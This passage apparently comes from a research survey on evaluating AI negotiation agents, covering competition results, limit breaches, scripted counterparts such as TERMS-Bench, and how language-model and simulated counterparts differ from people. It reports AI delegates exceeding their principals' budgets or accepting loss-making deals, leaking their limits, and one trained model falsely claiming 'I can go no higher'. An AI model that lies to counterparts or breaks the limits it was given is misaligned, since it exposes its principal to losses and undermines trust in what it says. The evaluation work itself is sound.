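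AgentGG won among 21 programs, with an average individual utility of 0.76. Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that a partial ranking can contain enough information to reconstruct the useful part of a utility function. They also ranked the programs on the same runs by the product of the two sides' utilities, as a measure of fairness. This change in scoring rule moved winkyAgent from seventh to first and AgentGG from first to fifth.

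In 2020, programs could also ask the user where a particular deal belonged in the ranking. Each question cost 0.01 or 0.001 of utility, depending on the session, and the final score was utility minus these costs. The results for the five finalists, out of 13 entrants, come from Yildirim, Sunman and Aydoğan (2023), in *AhBuNe Agent*:

| Program | Utility | Cost of questions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
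| AhBuNe Agent | 0.662 | 0.007 | 0.655 |
| Hamming Agent | 0.648 | 0 | 0.648 |
| Shine Agent | 0.659 | 0.019 | 0.640 |
| AgentKT | 0.664 | 0.030 | 0.634 |
| ANGELparty | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 |

AgentKT got the best deals for its user but came fourth because it asked a fixed number of questions regardless of how much information it already had. Two finalists asked no questions. In *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*, Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald (2021) infer that the initial rankings were already informative enough, though they don't expect this to hold in general. The winner reached agreement in only 52% of its negotiations, against 70% for the runner-up, because it held out for better terms. Its agreements averaged 0.86, against 0.75 for the runner-up, and it still received the value of its outside option when a negotiation failed.

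Renting (2025) reports in *Learning in automated negotiation* that the competition went back to complete utility functions in 2021. In both earlier contests, a true utility function existed and the organisers knew it. Real evaluators lack that advantage, because a principal who asked for "cheap and soon" may never have settled on a trade-off between the two. The contests show that programs can act well on an incomplete brief, but not which weights an evaluator should use for scoring. Ninagawa and colleagues suggest that future programs should learn a probability distribution over possible utility functions instead of a single estimate. An evaluator could use the same kind of distribution to average the score over possible weights.

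### Broken limits and bad tails

Two policies with the same average can differ in ways that matter a great deal to the principal, such as how often they accept loss-making contracts. Liang and Xu measured this by telling every model to refuse any contract with a negative expected profit, then having each model negotiate with a copy of itself. In deals between the weakest models, one side accepted such a contract 19.2% of the time. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the three flagships, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of the nine models, at 36.2%.

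The summary figures barely reflected this. Across all nine models, 98.9% of negotiations ended in agreement, and the two sides together achieved 95.4% of the possible profit. Loss-making deals explained only about half a percentage point of the shortfall, because a price that causes one side a loss increases the other side's profit.

A policy that never breaches a limit in testing may still do so occasionally. If n independent runs contain no breach, the 95% upper limit on the breach rate is roughly 3 ÷ n, so the flagships' true rate could be as high as 0.4% despite their 720 deals without a breach. When Liang and Xu paired flagships from different companies, 3 of 1,440 deals were loss-making, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reports that a specially trained seller never sold below cost in 256 runs, while frontier models did so in up to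 38.3% of runs. That is a large improvement, but the trained seller's true rate could still be about 1%.

Some evaluators include breaches in the average by subtracting a penalty. Liu and colleagues scored a run −1 whenever the buyer offered more than its budget. Llama 3.3 70B and a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B both averaged −0.007 under this rule, but Llama exceeded its budget in 15.6% of runs and Qwen in 6.3%. Any penalty determines how much success offsets a breach. Here, one negotiation in which the buyer captured the whole zone offsets one breach, which many principals wouldn't accept. A clearer method is to set a maximum breach rate, discard the policies that exceed it, and rank the rest by expected outcome. The evaluator should also test the limit against difficult counterparts, since Llama's breach rate rose to 52% when the seller was stubborn.

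Bad results can also occur within the limits. Suppose policy C always saves the principal $800. Policy D saves $900 in 19 negotiations out of 20, and in the other buys a van with a failing gearbox and loses $1,100. Both average $800, but the average of the worst 5% of runs is +$800 for C and −$1,100 for D. With 400 runs, this second figure uses only 20 of them, so it is much less precise than the overall average. Average utility would be enough if the utility function included the principal's dislike of large losses, but briefs rarely mention that dislike. A firm that signs thousands of small contracts can absorb D's occasional loss more easily than someone buying one van.

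### Leaks and false statements

Two transcripts from Liu and colleagues show why the price doesn't fully capture what the delegate did. In both, the buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model offered $56, called it "my max budget", and paid it. The trained model offered $30, said "I can go no higher", and got the cologne for that price.

The untrained model leaked its limit and got a surplus share of zero, so its score reflected a bad deal. But a leak may not lower the run's score, because the simulated seller may ignore it or the harm may come in a later negotiation with the same seller. The evaluator should therefore search the transcripts for leaks and report how often they occur.

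The trained model earned a share of 0.79 by saying it could go no higher, when it could have gone $26 higher. Some principals regard this as ordinary bluffing, while others would not want it said in their name. Inventing a rival offer might also expose the principal to legal claims. In a simulation, the evaluator knows the delegate's limit, so they can check such statements and recompute the average without the runs that contain false ones. If a policy then loses its lead, the principal should know before choosing it.

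*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) notes that automatic verification finds breaches of rules that someone can specify, but not manipulative framing that leaves every checkable field valid. A delegate can also mislead through its offers alone. AhBuNe Agent, the 2020 winner, was designed to begin with offers below its best and then ask for more, so that opponents might misread its preferences and mistake the change for a concession.

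### The objection that an expected score is still an outcome

Averaging removes much of the luck from an outcome, but it doesn't assess whether the delegate reasoned well. The best evidence that this matters comes from Cosentino and colleagues, who gave some of their car negotiators a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. The informed negotiators described those preferences accurately in their reasoning but didn't use them to their own advantage. When only the seller had the information, the seller's average utility fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72. Final prices followed the first price anyone mentioned much more closely than the weights. The buyers scored well largely because the sellers were accommodating, and averaging over more sellers of the same kind would not have revealed this.

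To see what was going wrong, Cosentino and colleagues scored individual turns on whether each new offer moved towards what the negotiator believed the other side wanted, and whether it also improved the outcome on the negotiator's own top priorities. On turns with a concession, the gain on those priorities was typically near zero or negative.

A principal choosing a delegate mainly wants to know what results to expect, and a sensible-looking process doesn't reliably predict them, as Microsoft's benchmark showed. Cosentino and colleagues found something similar when they required negotiators to state what they would give and what they wanted in return before each offer. Individual turns looked more strategic, but among informed negotiators the share of failed talks rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient.

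Bad reasoning also tends to lower the expected score if the test includes situations where it leads to bad deals. A buyer that bases its offers on the first price mentioned will do badly against sellers who open high. But the score reflects only the situations in the test. If every simulated seller is accommodating, a weak negotiator and a strong one may get similar scores, and turn-by-turn measures may be the only sign that the weak one will struggle elsewhere.

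## Scripted counterparts whose rules are known

A scripted counterpart follows written rules for making and accepting offers. Because the evaluator knows these rules, they can tell whether a good result came from a capable delegate or a soft opponent, and calculate what a different move would probably have earned.

### A price that falls as the deadline nears

The simplest script sets the counterpart's price by the clock. The standard formula comes from Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, who designed it for programs that would negotiate over services inside British Telecom, such as surveying a customer's site. For a seller it is

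price at time t = floor + (1 − α(t)) × (highest price − floor)

α(t) = κ + (1 − κ) × (t ÷ T)^(1/β)

Here T is the deadline, and α is the fraction of the distance from the highest price to the floor that the seller has given up so far. κ sets the opening offer, and β sets the shape of the schedule. Suppose the van seller starts at $11,000, has a floor of $8,000 and allows ten rounds, with κ = 0.

| Round | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
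| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| 2 | $10,999 | $10,400 | $8,826 |
| 5 | $10,906 | $9,500 | $8,388 |
| 8 | $10,017 | $8,600 | $8,131 |
| 9 | $9,229 | $8,300 | $8,063 |
| 10 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

With β below 1, the seller concedes late, which Faratin and colleagues call a Boulware tactic. With β above 1, it concedes early. The seller accepts any offer that beats the price it is about to ask. A buyer who offers $9,000 every time would get the van in round 2 from the early conceder, in round 7 from the steady one and in round 10 from the late one. A buyer who quit in round 8 would miss the deal with the late conceder.

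This schedule doesn't depend on what the buyer does, so a buyer who knew the rule could wait for the last round and pay each of the three sellers $8,000. Faratin and colleagues also describe tactics that imitate the other side's recent concessions, and they combine tactics by taking a weighted average. If the time-based tactic gives $9,500, the imitative tactic gives $9,900, and the time-based tactic has three times the weight, the seller asks $9,600.

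### How the counterpart in TERMS-Bench decides

TERMS-Bench, the price-negotiation benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, uses a more elaborate script. Before each run, the software draws three hidden traits for the counterpart: a reservation value, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Prices run from 0 to 100, and the talks last up to ten rounds. For example, the counterpart could be a seller with a floor of 40, an urgency of 0.5 and a neutral stance.

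The counterpart's first price is a random 20% to 80% of the way from the floor to the top of the range, adjusted for urgency and stance. A draw of 50% gives a first price of about 65.5. Without this randomness, the delegate could almost work out the floor from the first price.

When the delegate makes an offer, the seller rejects anything below its floor. Otherwise it accepts with a probability that depends on a score:

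score = 6 × margin + urgency − 2 × (1 − √(round ÷ 10)) + reaction to recent offers

probability of acceptance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

The margin is the offer minus the floor, divided by the price range. An offer of 50 in round 5 has a margin of 0.10, which gives a score of 0.51 and a 63% chance of acceptance. The last term adds the effect of the seller's stance. If the delegate has been repeating its offer of 50, under the mildest settings a conciliatory seller accepts 71% of the time and an aggressive one 50%. How firm the delegate should be therefore depends on the seller's stance, which the delegate can't see.

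From round 5 onwards, the seller may walk away, but only from an offer below its floor. An offer 10 points below that floor has an 18% chance of ending the talks in round 5 and a 50% chance in round 10.

If the seller neither accepts nor leaves, it lowers its price by a fraction of the remaining distance to its floor, plus random noise. For this seller the fraction is 26%, so the price falls from 65.5 to about 58.9. Urgency raises the fraction, and rapid concessions by the delegate reduce it. Under the harshest settings, an aggressive seller with the same urgency stops conceding if the delegate has been raising its offer by 10 points a round.

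The software then picks a tone and a posture (conceding, holding firm or applying pressure), and GPT-5.2 writes a short message to match.

### Six families and three regimes

Zhang and colleagues use the same equations with different settings to create six families of counterpart. The delegate isn't told which one it faces.

| Family | Reaction to the delegate's recent offers | Words |
| --- | --- | --- |
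| Candid | Weak | Reflect the true stance |
| Taciturn | Weak | Always neutral |
| Expressive | Strong | Reflect the true stance |
| Strategic | Strong | Always neutral |
| Stochastic | Moderate, with noisy prices | Reflect the stance only loosely |
| Adversarial | Very strong; 80% are aggressive | Always negative and pressing |

The first four families form a controlled comparison. Candid and Taciturn counterparts follow the same pricing rules and differ only in whether their words carry information, and the same is true of Expressive and Strategic ones.

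Each family appears in three regimes. In the first, a deal is possible. The second has the same price limits, but the counterpart tends to be more urgent, which tests whether the delegate takes advantage of that urgency. In the third, the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so no deal is possible.

Each model had 1,800 runs, 100 for each combination of family and regime, and 600 of them had no zone of agreement. The delegate was the buyer in half the runs and the seller in the other half, and each side opened equally often. Three simple programs were run on the same scenarios as the models. With each offer, they conceded 1%, 10% and 30%, respectively, of the remaining distance to their own limit.

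### What the 13 models did

Twelve of the 13 models reached agreement in at least 95% of the runs where a deal was possible, and their average surplus shares ranged from 0.52 for Doubao to 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model included for reference, reached agreement in 52% of those runs and averaged 0.19. All three simple programs had higher averages than GPT-4o-mini, at 0.27, 0.29 and 0.39.

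The transcripts show how such gaps arise. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 was selling with a floor of 49.6 to a buyer who would pay up to 82.6. It opened at 88, came down in small steps, and sold at 79, a surplus share of 0.89. In another, GPT-4o-mini had a floor of 30.9 and the buyer's limit was 51.6. It opened at 90, received one counter-offer and ended the talks.

The counterpart's rules are mirror images for buyers and sellers, so the benchmark can also show whether a model does better in one role than the other. Twelve of the 13 models earned more as sellers, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest advantage, at 0.11. The models may be more willing to ask for a high price than to offer a low one, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out that the limits on allowed prices explain the gap by leaving sellers more room for an ambitious opening.

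Averages also obscure a change in ranking on the hardest scenarios. Zhang and colleagues sorted the scenarios into five levels of difficulty, based mainly on how narrow the zone was. In the first four levels, the ranking stayed close to the overall one. In the hardest, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first to fifth and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from fifth to first.

A commercial version of the benchmark adds resale values, order sizes and overheads. Over 192 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and the best of the simple programs earned $48,776. Claude still missed 29% of the available profit.

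### Do informative words hurt?

Zhang and colleagues found that models did worse when the counterpart's words revealed its stance, the opposite of what one would expect. All 13 models got a lower surplus share from the Candid and Expressive families than from the Taciturn and Strategic ones, by between 0.009 and 0.072. They attribute this to models conceding too much in response to friendly words and responding badly to pressure.

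Some of this difference probably comes from the scenarios. Each family has its own random draws of the hidden traits, and every model faced the same draws. If the informative families happened to get tougher counterparts, all 13 models would have done worse on them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

The simple programs offer a check because they ignore words, so words can't explain any "penalty" found with them. Averaging their published results in the same way gives a penalty of about 0.04 for the program that concedes 10% at a time, 0.03 for the one that concedes 1%, and close to zero for the one that concedes 30%.

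A better test compares the same scenarios with and without messages. Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-5, which averaged 0.522 with the counterpart's messages and 0.558 without them. They repeated the comparison after giving the model extra facts about the counterpart, and it did better without messages each time, by 0.02 to 0.04. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with messages in most of these comparisons. So messages seem to reduce the surplus that at least one strong model gets, but the comparison between families is a poor way to estimate by how much.

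### Why false agreements were so rare

When no price was within both sides' limits, 12 of the 13 models never made a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one deal in 600 runs. This is only weak evidence of good judgement, because the script makes such errors difficult. The counterpart never proposes or accepts a price beyond its own limit, so a deal requires the delegate to break its own limit by enough to reach the counterpart's.

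The counterpart also ends most of these talks itself. Claude Opus 4.7 left only 7.5% of the impossible negotiations, and in nearly all the others it kept bargaining until the counterpart walked away. The benchmark doesn't penalize this, but it could waste a lot of a principal's time. GPT-4o-mini left every impossible negotiation itself, but it also left about half of the possible ones, so it can't have been good at telling them apart.

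The agreement rate can miss breaches, too. Qwen3.6-Plus offered or accepted a price beyond its own limit in 37 of the 600 runs, and 36 of these produced no deal. With a more flexible counterpart, more of them might have ended in deals at a loss.

### Computing the best policy

Since the rules are known, software can calculate how a delegate should play against them. It starts with the last round and works backwards, a method called backward induction. At each point it compares accepting the current price, leaving with nothing, and making each possible offer. The value of an offer is

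value of offering p = average over possible counterparts of [P(accept) × gain at p + P(counter-offer) × value of the next round]

Suppose the van buyer has one offer left and a limit of $10,000. The seller's floor is either $8,000 or $9,200, with equal probability, and for simplicity the seller accepts any offer at or above it. Offering $8,000 is worth $1,000 on average (half of a $2,000 gain) and offering $9,200 is worth a certain $800, so the buyer should offer $8,000. If the seller's earlier behaviour had reduced the chance of the lower floor to 30%, offering $8,000 would be worth $600 on average and the buyer should offer $9,200. The software can then use the value of reaching the last round to choose the best move in round 9, and so on back to the first.

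The full calculation in TERMS-Bench covers about 300 combinations of reservation value, urgency and stance, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one after every response. It also receives the counterpart's tone and posture directly, whereas a delegate has to infer them from the message.

By this standard, the 12 stronger models achieved between 57% and 77% of the best policy's result, and GPT-4o-mini achieved 22%. In Zhang and colleagues' derivation, the best policy acts on probabilities, as in the example above. But in a results table they call it a "full-information oracle", which would mean that it knows the hidden traits.

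The distinction matters because a delegate can't be expected to match an opponent's exact floor without knowing it. In runs where a deal was possible, the best policy gained about 22.5 points on average, and the median zone was 24.6 points wide. The policy therefore captured roughly nine-tenths of the surplus, which seems high if it had to guess. If it knew the hidden traits, part of the gap between it and the models was unavoidable.

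### Splitting the shortfall into three parts

To find out why a model falls short, Zhang and colleagues reran it with more information. They compared four average results:

- the model's normal result;
- its result when it also gets the correct probabilities for the counterpart's traits, updated every round;
- its result when it gets the actual traits;
- the result of the best policy.

The gain from the first to the second is the inference component, which measures how much the model lost by misreading the counterpart. The gain from the second to the third is the uncertainty component, which measures the value of having the facts rather than only their probabilities. The remaining gap between the third and the best policy is the control component, which measures how much the model loses by bargaining badly even when it has the facts.

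Suppose the four averages are 0.60, 0.58, 0.90 and 0.88. The total shortfall is 0.28. Inference contributes −0.02 (−7% of the total), uncertainty 0.32 (114%) and control −0.02 (−7%). The contributions can be negative because they are differences between experiments.

A negative inference component means that the model bargained worse after receiving the correct probabilities. It may have been unable to turn them into a price, or the extra text may have distracted it. A negative control component means that the model, once it was given the traits, beat the policy calculated to be best. This can happen because the calculation uses a coarse grid of prices and traits. It can also happen if the calculated policy acts only on probabilities, because the model then has more information.

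The published results for four models are below. Each row adds up to 100%, so the figures that Zhang and colleagues don't state separately can be calculated from the rest.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

Information barely helped GPT-4o-mini, so the model must have been using it badly. A separate experiment supports this. When Zhang and colleagues told the models everything about the counterpart, including its exact limit, GPT-5 rose from 0.56 to 0.97 and GPT-4o-mini stayed at about 0.18.

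The result for Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on what information the best policy has. If that policy has access to the hidden traits, most of Claude's shortfall comes from not having that information, and a better negotiator might not do much better. If it acts only on probabilities, it has almost the same information as Claude had in the second experiment. Nearly the whole shortfall then comes from Claude using its information poorly, and the label "uncertainty" is misleading.

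The GPT-5 experiment may be more useful than the percentages for improving a delegate. Explaining the counterpart's rules raised GPT-5's surplus share from 0.56 to 0.61, adding the counterpart's family, urgency and stance raised it to 0.64, and revealing the counterpart's reservation value raised it to 0.97. A better estimate of the reservation value would therefore help much more than better guesses about urgency or stance.

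### What the known rules allow, and where they stop

With a fixed script, the evaluator can attribute a difference in results between two delegates to the delegates themselves, and can remove the counterpart's messages without changing its prices. A language-model counterpart might bargain differently when its wording changes, which would make the experiment hard to interpret.

However, the best policy is best only against these rules, some of which are odd. The seller described earlier, with a floor of 40, would accept an opening offer of exactly 40 about 30% of the time. It never walks away from an offer at or above its floor, even if the delegate keeps repeating it. Under the mildest settings, a buyer who offered 40 in all ten rounds would get that price 99.9% of the time. The same tactic could lose the deal against a seller who took offence at the third identical offer. A delegate that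 avoids this tactic may therefore score worse in TERMS-Bench but do better elsewhere.

The six families test only a limited kind of variety, because they share these equations. Zhang and colleagues say they didn't estimate the script from human behaviour, and they list studies with people as a next step. Automatically tuning GPT-5's instructions against the same script raised its score, but that can't show whether the new instructions would work against other counterparts.

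Zhang and colleagues also tested 11 of the models with prices and descriptions of 831 Amazon products. The median zone of agreement covered about a quarter of the allowed price range in the original version, but only 1.3% with Amazon prices. Trying prices across the whole range was therefore unlikely to find the zone, and a delegate had to start from the product's usual price. Claude Opus 4.6's score improved slightly, from 0.69 to 0.71, while Qwen3.6-Plus's fell from 0.60 to 0.49.

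The two rankings were still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the artificial prices. But the counterpart followed the same rules in both versions, with the same chances of accepting, leaving and conceding, so the correlation can't show that the ranking would hold against people, or even a different script.

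The script ignores what the delegate writes, which is its most serious limitation for testing language models. Its equations for accepting, leaving and conceding use only prices, time and the hidden traits. It therefore responds to a delegate that makes a good argument, invents a rival offer or reveals its limit as it would to one that makes the same offers in silence. Liu's scripted counterpart at least punishes a delegate for revealing its limit. To measure the effect of what a delegate writes, the evaluator needs a counterpart that can understand it.

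## Language-model counterparts and how far they resemble people

A language-model counterpart is a language model instructed to play the other side, such as the van seller. Unlike the TERMS-Bench script, it can respond to what the delegate writes. But nobody has written down the rules it bargains by, so the evaluator has to run experiments to learn how it behaves, and compare it with people to learn whether it behaves like them.

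### Building one

Most language-model counterparts have the same five parts. For the van seller they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Role | A private owner selling a used van, asking $11,000 |
| Private limits | Accept nothing below $8,000, and don't reveal this |
| Persona | Friendly but impatient |
| Memory | The conversation so far, plus the seller's private notes |
| Reply format | A message, an offer in dollars, and a choice to continue, accept or leave |

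The limits have to be exact because the score depends on them. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tell a model that it is selling a house with an asking price of $240,000 and must not accept less than $225,000. When a negotiation covers several issues, the counterpart also needs priorities. *SoCRATES* (2026), a test of AI mediators, divides 100 points among each simulated party's interests and tells the party to push for those with many points and be flexible on the rest.

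The persona describes how the counterpart behaves. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) uses seven personas, including cooperative, selfish, cunning and desperate. A persona can easily clash with the role. For example, one of the paper's sample prompts tells a seller to beg in order to spend less, which is a buyer's aim.

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting an AI agent's warmth and dominance on numerical scales. They warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and that the effect may differ between models. They also consider an AI agent's ability to stay warm when the other side is hostile an advantage. This consistency is useful in a controlled experiment, but it makes the agent a poor copy of a person, because hostility changes how people behave.

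The simplest way to give a simulated counterpart memory is to show the model the whole conversation at every turn, as Shah and colleagues do. *SoCRATES* also has each party write a private thought of up to two sentences before it speaks, and later shows that party its own thoughts again.

A message such as "I could maybe do $9,000 if you pick it up today" might be an offer or only a hint, so Shah and colleagues ask for replies with three separate fields: a message, the current offer, and a true-or-false answer to whether the two sides have a deal. The software can then score the offer without interpreting the message, and can block an offer that breaks the seller's limit. It should also record any mismatch, such as a message that mentions $9,000 with $9,500 in the offer field. The evaluator should decide in advance which one counts.

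### What language adds

An experiment with people shows how much difference conversation makes. Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues (2023), in *Language of Bargaining*, had pairs of people negotiate the price of a house. In one round, they could only type numbers. In the other, each person had a new partner and talked over an audio call. The average price was almost the same, but much else changed:

| | Numbers only | Conversation |
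| --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiations | 230 | 178 |
| Ended in agreement | 90.0% | 97.2% |
| Average price | $229,900 | $229,800 |
| Standard deviation of price | $10,400 | $3,100 |
| New offers per negotiation | 17.9 | 6.1 |

A counterpart that exchanges only numbers could get the average price right and still misrepresent how often talks fail and how much prices vary.

Heddaya and colleagues cite Lee and Ames's finding that a buyer who says "I can't pay more" influences the seller more than one who says "it's not worth more".

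Free text also affects negotiations between language models, but which side it helps depends on the model. When Liang and Xu removed it from their supply-contract negotiations, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini playing both sides. With the mid-tier and flagship Gemini models, the seller gained instead.

### What it costs

An evaluator cannot calculate the best policy against a language-model counterpart because the rules it follows are hidden. Those rules may include simple ones that nobody intended. For example, the car negotiators that Cosentino and colleagues studied settled near the first price mentioned, so a delegate could score well against them just by opening with an extreme price.

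A model may also fail to stay in its role. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, sellers played by three of the four models often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users on whether they follow their instructions, which can detect this kind of error. It doesn't measure realism, and a seller could follow every instruction yet bargain unlike any real person.

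An agent's score can depend on which model plays its counterpart. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves customers of an online shop or an airline. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the shop tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But an evaluator who upgraded the customer model between two tests could easily mistake a higher score for an improvement in the agent.

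Sometimes an old test can't be repeated because the model it used is no longer available. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the benchmark's creators had, but it had been retired in October 2025. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

The choice of model also affects which side has the advantage in bargaining. When Liang and Xu had models negotiate with copies of themselves, buyers got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The models included GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Replacing an OpenAI seller with a Qwen seller in a test could make the same buying delegate look much better.

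### Prices in a house sale

Shah and colleagues compared models directly with people, using the house negotiation and the human data from Heddaya and colleagues. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. Each of four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 negotiated with itself 100 times.

| Negotiators | Median price, with language | Median price, numbers only |
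| --- | --- | --- |
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

People typically split the surplus evenly. With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, the buyer typically got all of it.

The instructions may explain part of this difference. The buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print give the model a target price of $225,000, which is the seller's secret limit. These prompts come from a later experiment that varied each side's bargaining position, but if the main comparison used the same target, the model buyers may have held out for $225,000 because it was their assigned target.

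Shah and colleagues describe an anchor as the initial offer, which is close to the usual meaning, but they calculate it as the midpoint of a curve fitted to all of a side's offers. By this measure, human buyers had an anchor of $230,500 and human sellers one of $229,500. These figures would make no sense as opening offers, because the buyer would start by offering more than the seller was asking. In the original data, early offers ranged from about $170,000 to $270,000. The model buyers' anchors of $225,000 therefore describe the middle of their bargaining range, and don't show that people open more moderately than models.

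Shah and colleagues also don't report how many people their comparison includes. The original experiment had 460 people in the numeric negotiations and 356 in the spoken ones, but each person was supposed to do one of each, so the total is probably closer to 460 than to 816. Shah and colleagues report about 5 rounds of offers in the human numeric negotiations, while Heddaya and colleagues report about 29 turns. Shah and colleagues may have counted differently or used only part of the data.

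Shah and colleagues also created six versions of the sale in which one or both sides were in a strong or weak position. For example, the seller might have many interested buyers or need to sell during a recession. When the prompt included details about the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six. No people played these versions, so this result can't be compared with human prices. Still, evaluators can't use a counterpart that ignores leverage to test whether a delegate can use it.

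### Similar totals from different behaviour

In the chip-trading experiment by Qian and colleagues, groups of people and groups of GPT-4o had similar joint gains but different styles. The 216 people traded for real money. The models and a program that the researchers call a Bayesian agent then played the same games from the same starting positions, and no player could send messages.

The Bayesian agent keeps a probability for each set of values the other players might place on their chips. It assumes they will accept any trade that benefits them, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. After each acceptance or refusal, it rules out the values that don't fit that response.

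Across the three versions of the game, groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible joint gain, people and GPT-4o achieved 54% to 69%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%. Only GPT-4o's results were close to those of people. People mostly proposed even swaps, while the language models sometimes offered up to five chips for each one they requested. Bayesian agents usually asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

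A simulated opponent could therefore match the human total while rewarding the wrong behaviour. A delegate that demands a lot would probably do better against GPT-4o's generous offers than against people who expect an even swap. It might also do well against Bayesian agents, because they accept any profitable trade, however one-sided. The experiment had no mixed groups, so it couldn't test either prediction.

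### Anger and walking away

In the chip game people only exchanged offers, but real negotiations can also involve blame and anger. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) studied a dispute over a sports jersey that a buyer had ordered online for a sick nephew. The two sides argued about a refund, a negative review and an apology. The study compared 248 conversations between people with 250 simulated by each of four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers gave the models personalities and priorities in the same proportions as in the human group.

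No model resembled people in every respect. To compare strategies, Kwon and colleagues measured how often negotiators appealed to interests, rights or power in each conversation, then compared these proportions between conversations. Claude was the closest match, and its conversations differed from human ones by almost the same amount as human conversations differed from each other.

But Claude was the worst match for human anger. An automatic classifier gave the human conversations an average anger score of 0.286. GPT-4.1, the closest model, scored about 0.47, and Claude about 0.65. Claude also almost never walked away, while 53% of Gemini's conversations ended with someone walking away. A delegate that handles angry opponents badly might lose many deals when tested against Gemini and almost none against Claude.

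The simulated conversations also varied less than the human ones, which ranged from calm to furious. This matters to a principal who wants to know how the delegate copes with unusually difficult people, because the simulator may produce too few of them even when it matches people on average.

### Simulated customers who are too helpful

The largest of these comparisons with people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then replaced the people with 31 different simulators.

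The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and it performed better with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details at once and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes. GPT-4o, for instance, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. It wrote a short reply in 1.0% of turns, compared with 29.0% for people.

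Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how the customer shares information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings of the agent. For each behaviour, the score is

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) ÷ (sum of the two rates)

GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ 64.3, or about 48. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator overall, had an index of 76.0. Separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored lowest on communication style, at 45.1.

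The formula compares overall rates, so a simulator can score well even if its customers vary too little. If every simulated customer were polite in exactly 15.3% of turns, the simulator would score 100 for politeness, even though some real customers are always polite and others never are.

The agent did worse with four of the simulators than with people. Other researchers had specially trained these models to imitate users or sound human, but Zhou and colleagues think the models had trouble following the complicated task instructions. The low success rates may therefore reflect those failures rather than realistic customer behavior.

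Seshadri and colleagues found that a single simulator underestimated an agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. They selected 18 shop tasks according to how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. GPT-4o succeeded with 30.8% of their US participants on tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

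Some of the first gap is probably a statistical effect. Five runs of a task with a true success rate of 20% will all fail about a third of the time, so tasks chosen because they failed would tend to succeed more often in new runs, even with the same simulator. The second gap is harder to explain this way.

The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator was also less accurate for the second group, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points compared with 11.7 for the first. A simulator that works well for one population may therefore be misleading for another.

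All the people in these two studies were customers, not bargainers. Giving the agent an order number helps both the customer and the agent, whereas a seller who reveals their lowest price usually loses money. Simulated sellers may also be too helpful, as the leaked limits in the house negotiations suggest. But the customer-service results can't be used to estimate how much less a simulated seller would accept than a human one. Gemini's walk-away rate in the jersey dispute also shows that language models aren't always accommodating.

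### Why the endings matter

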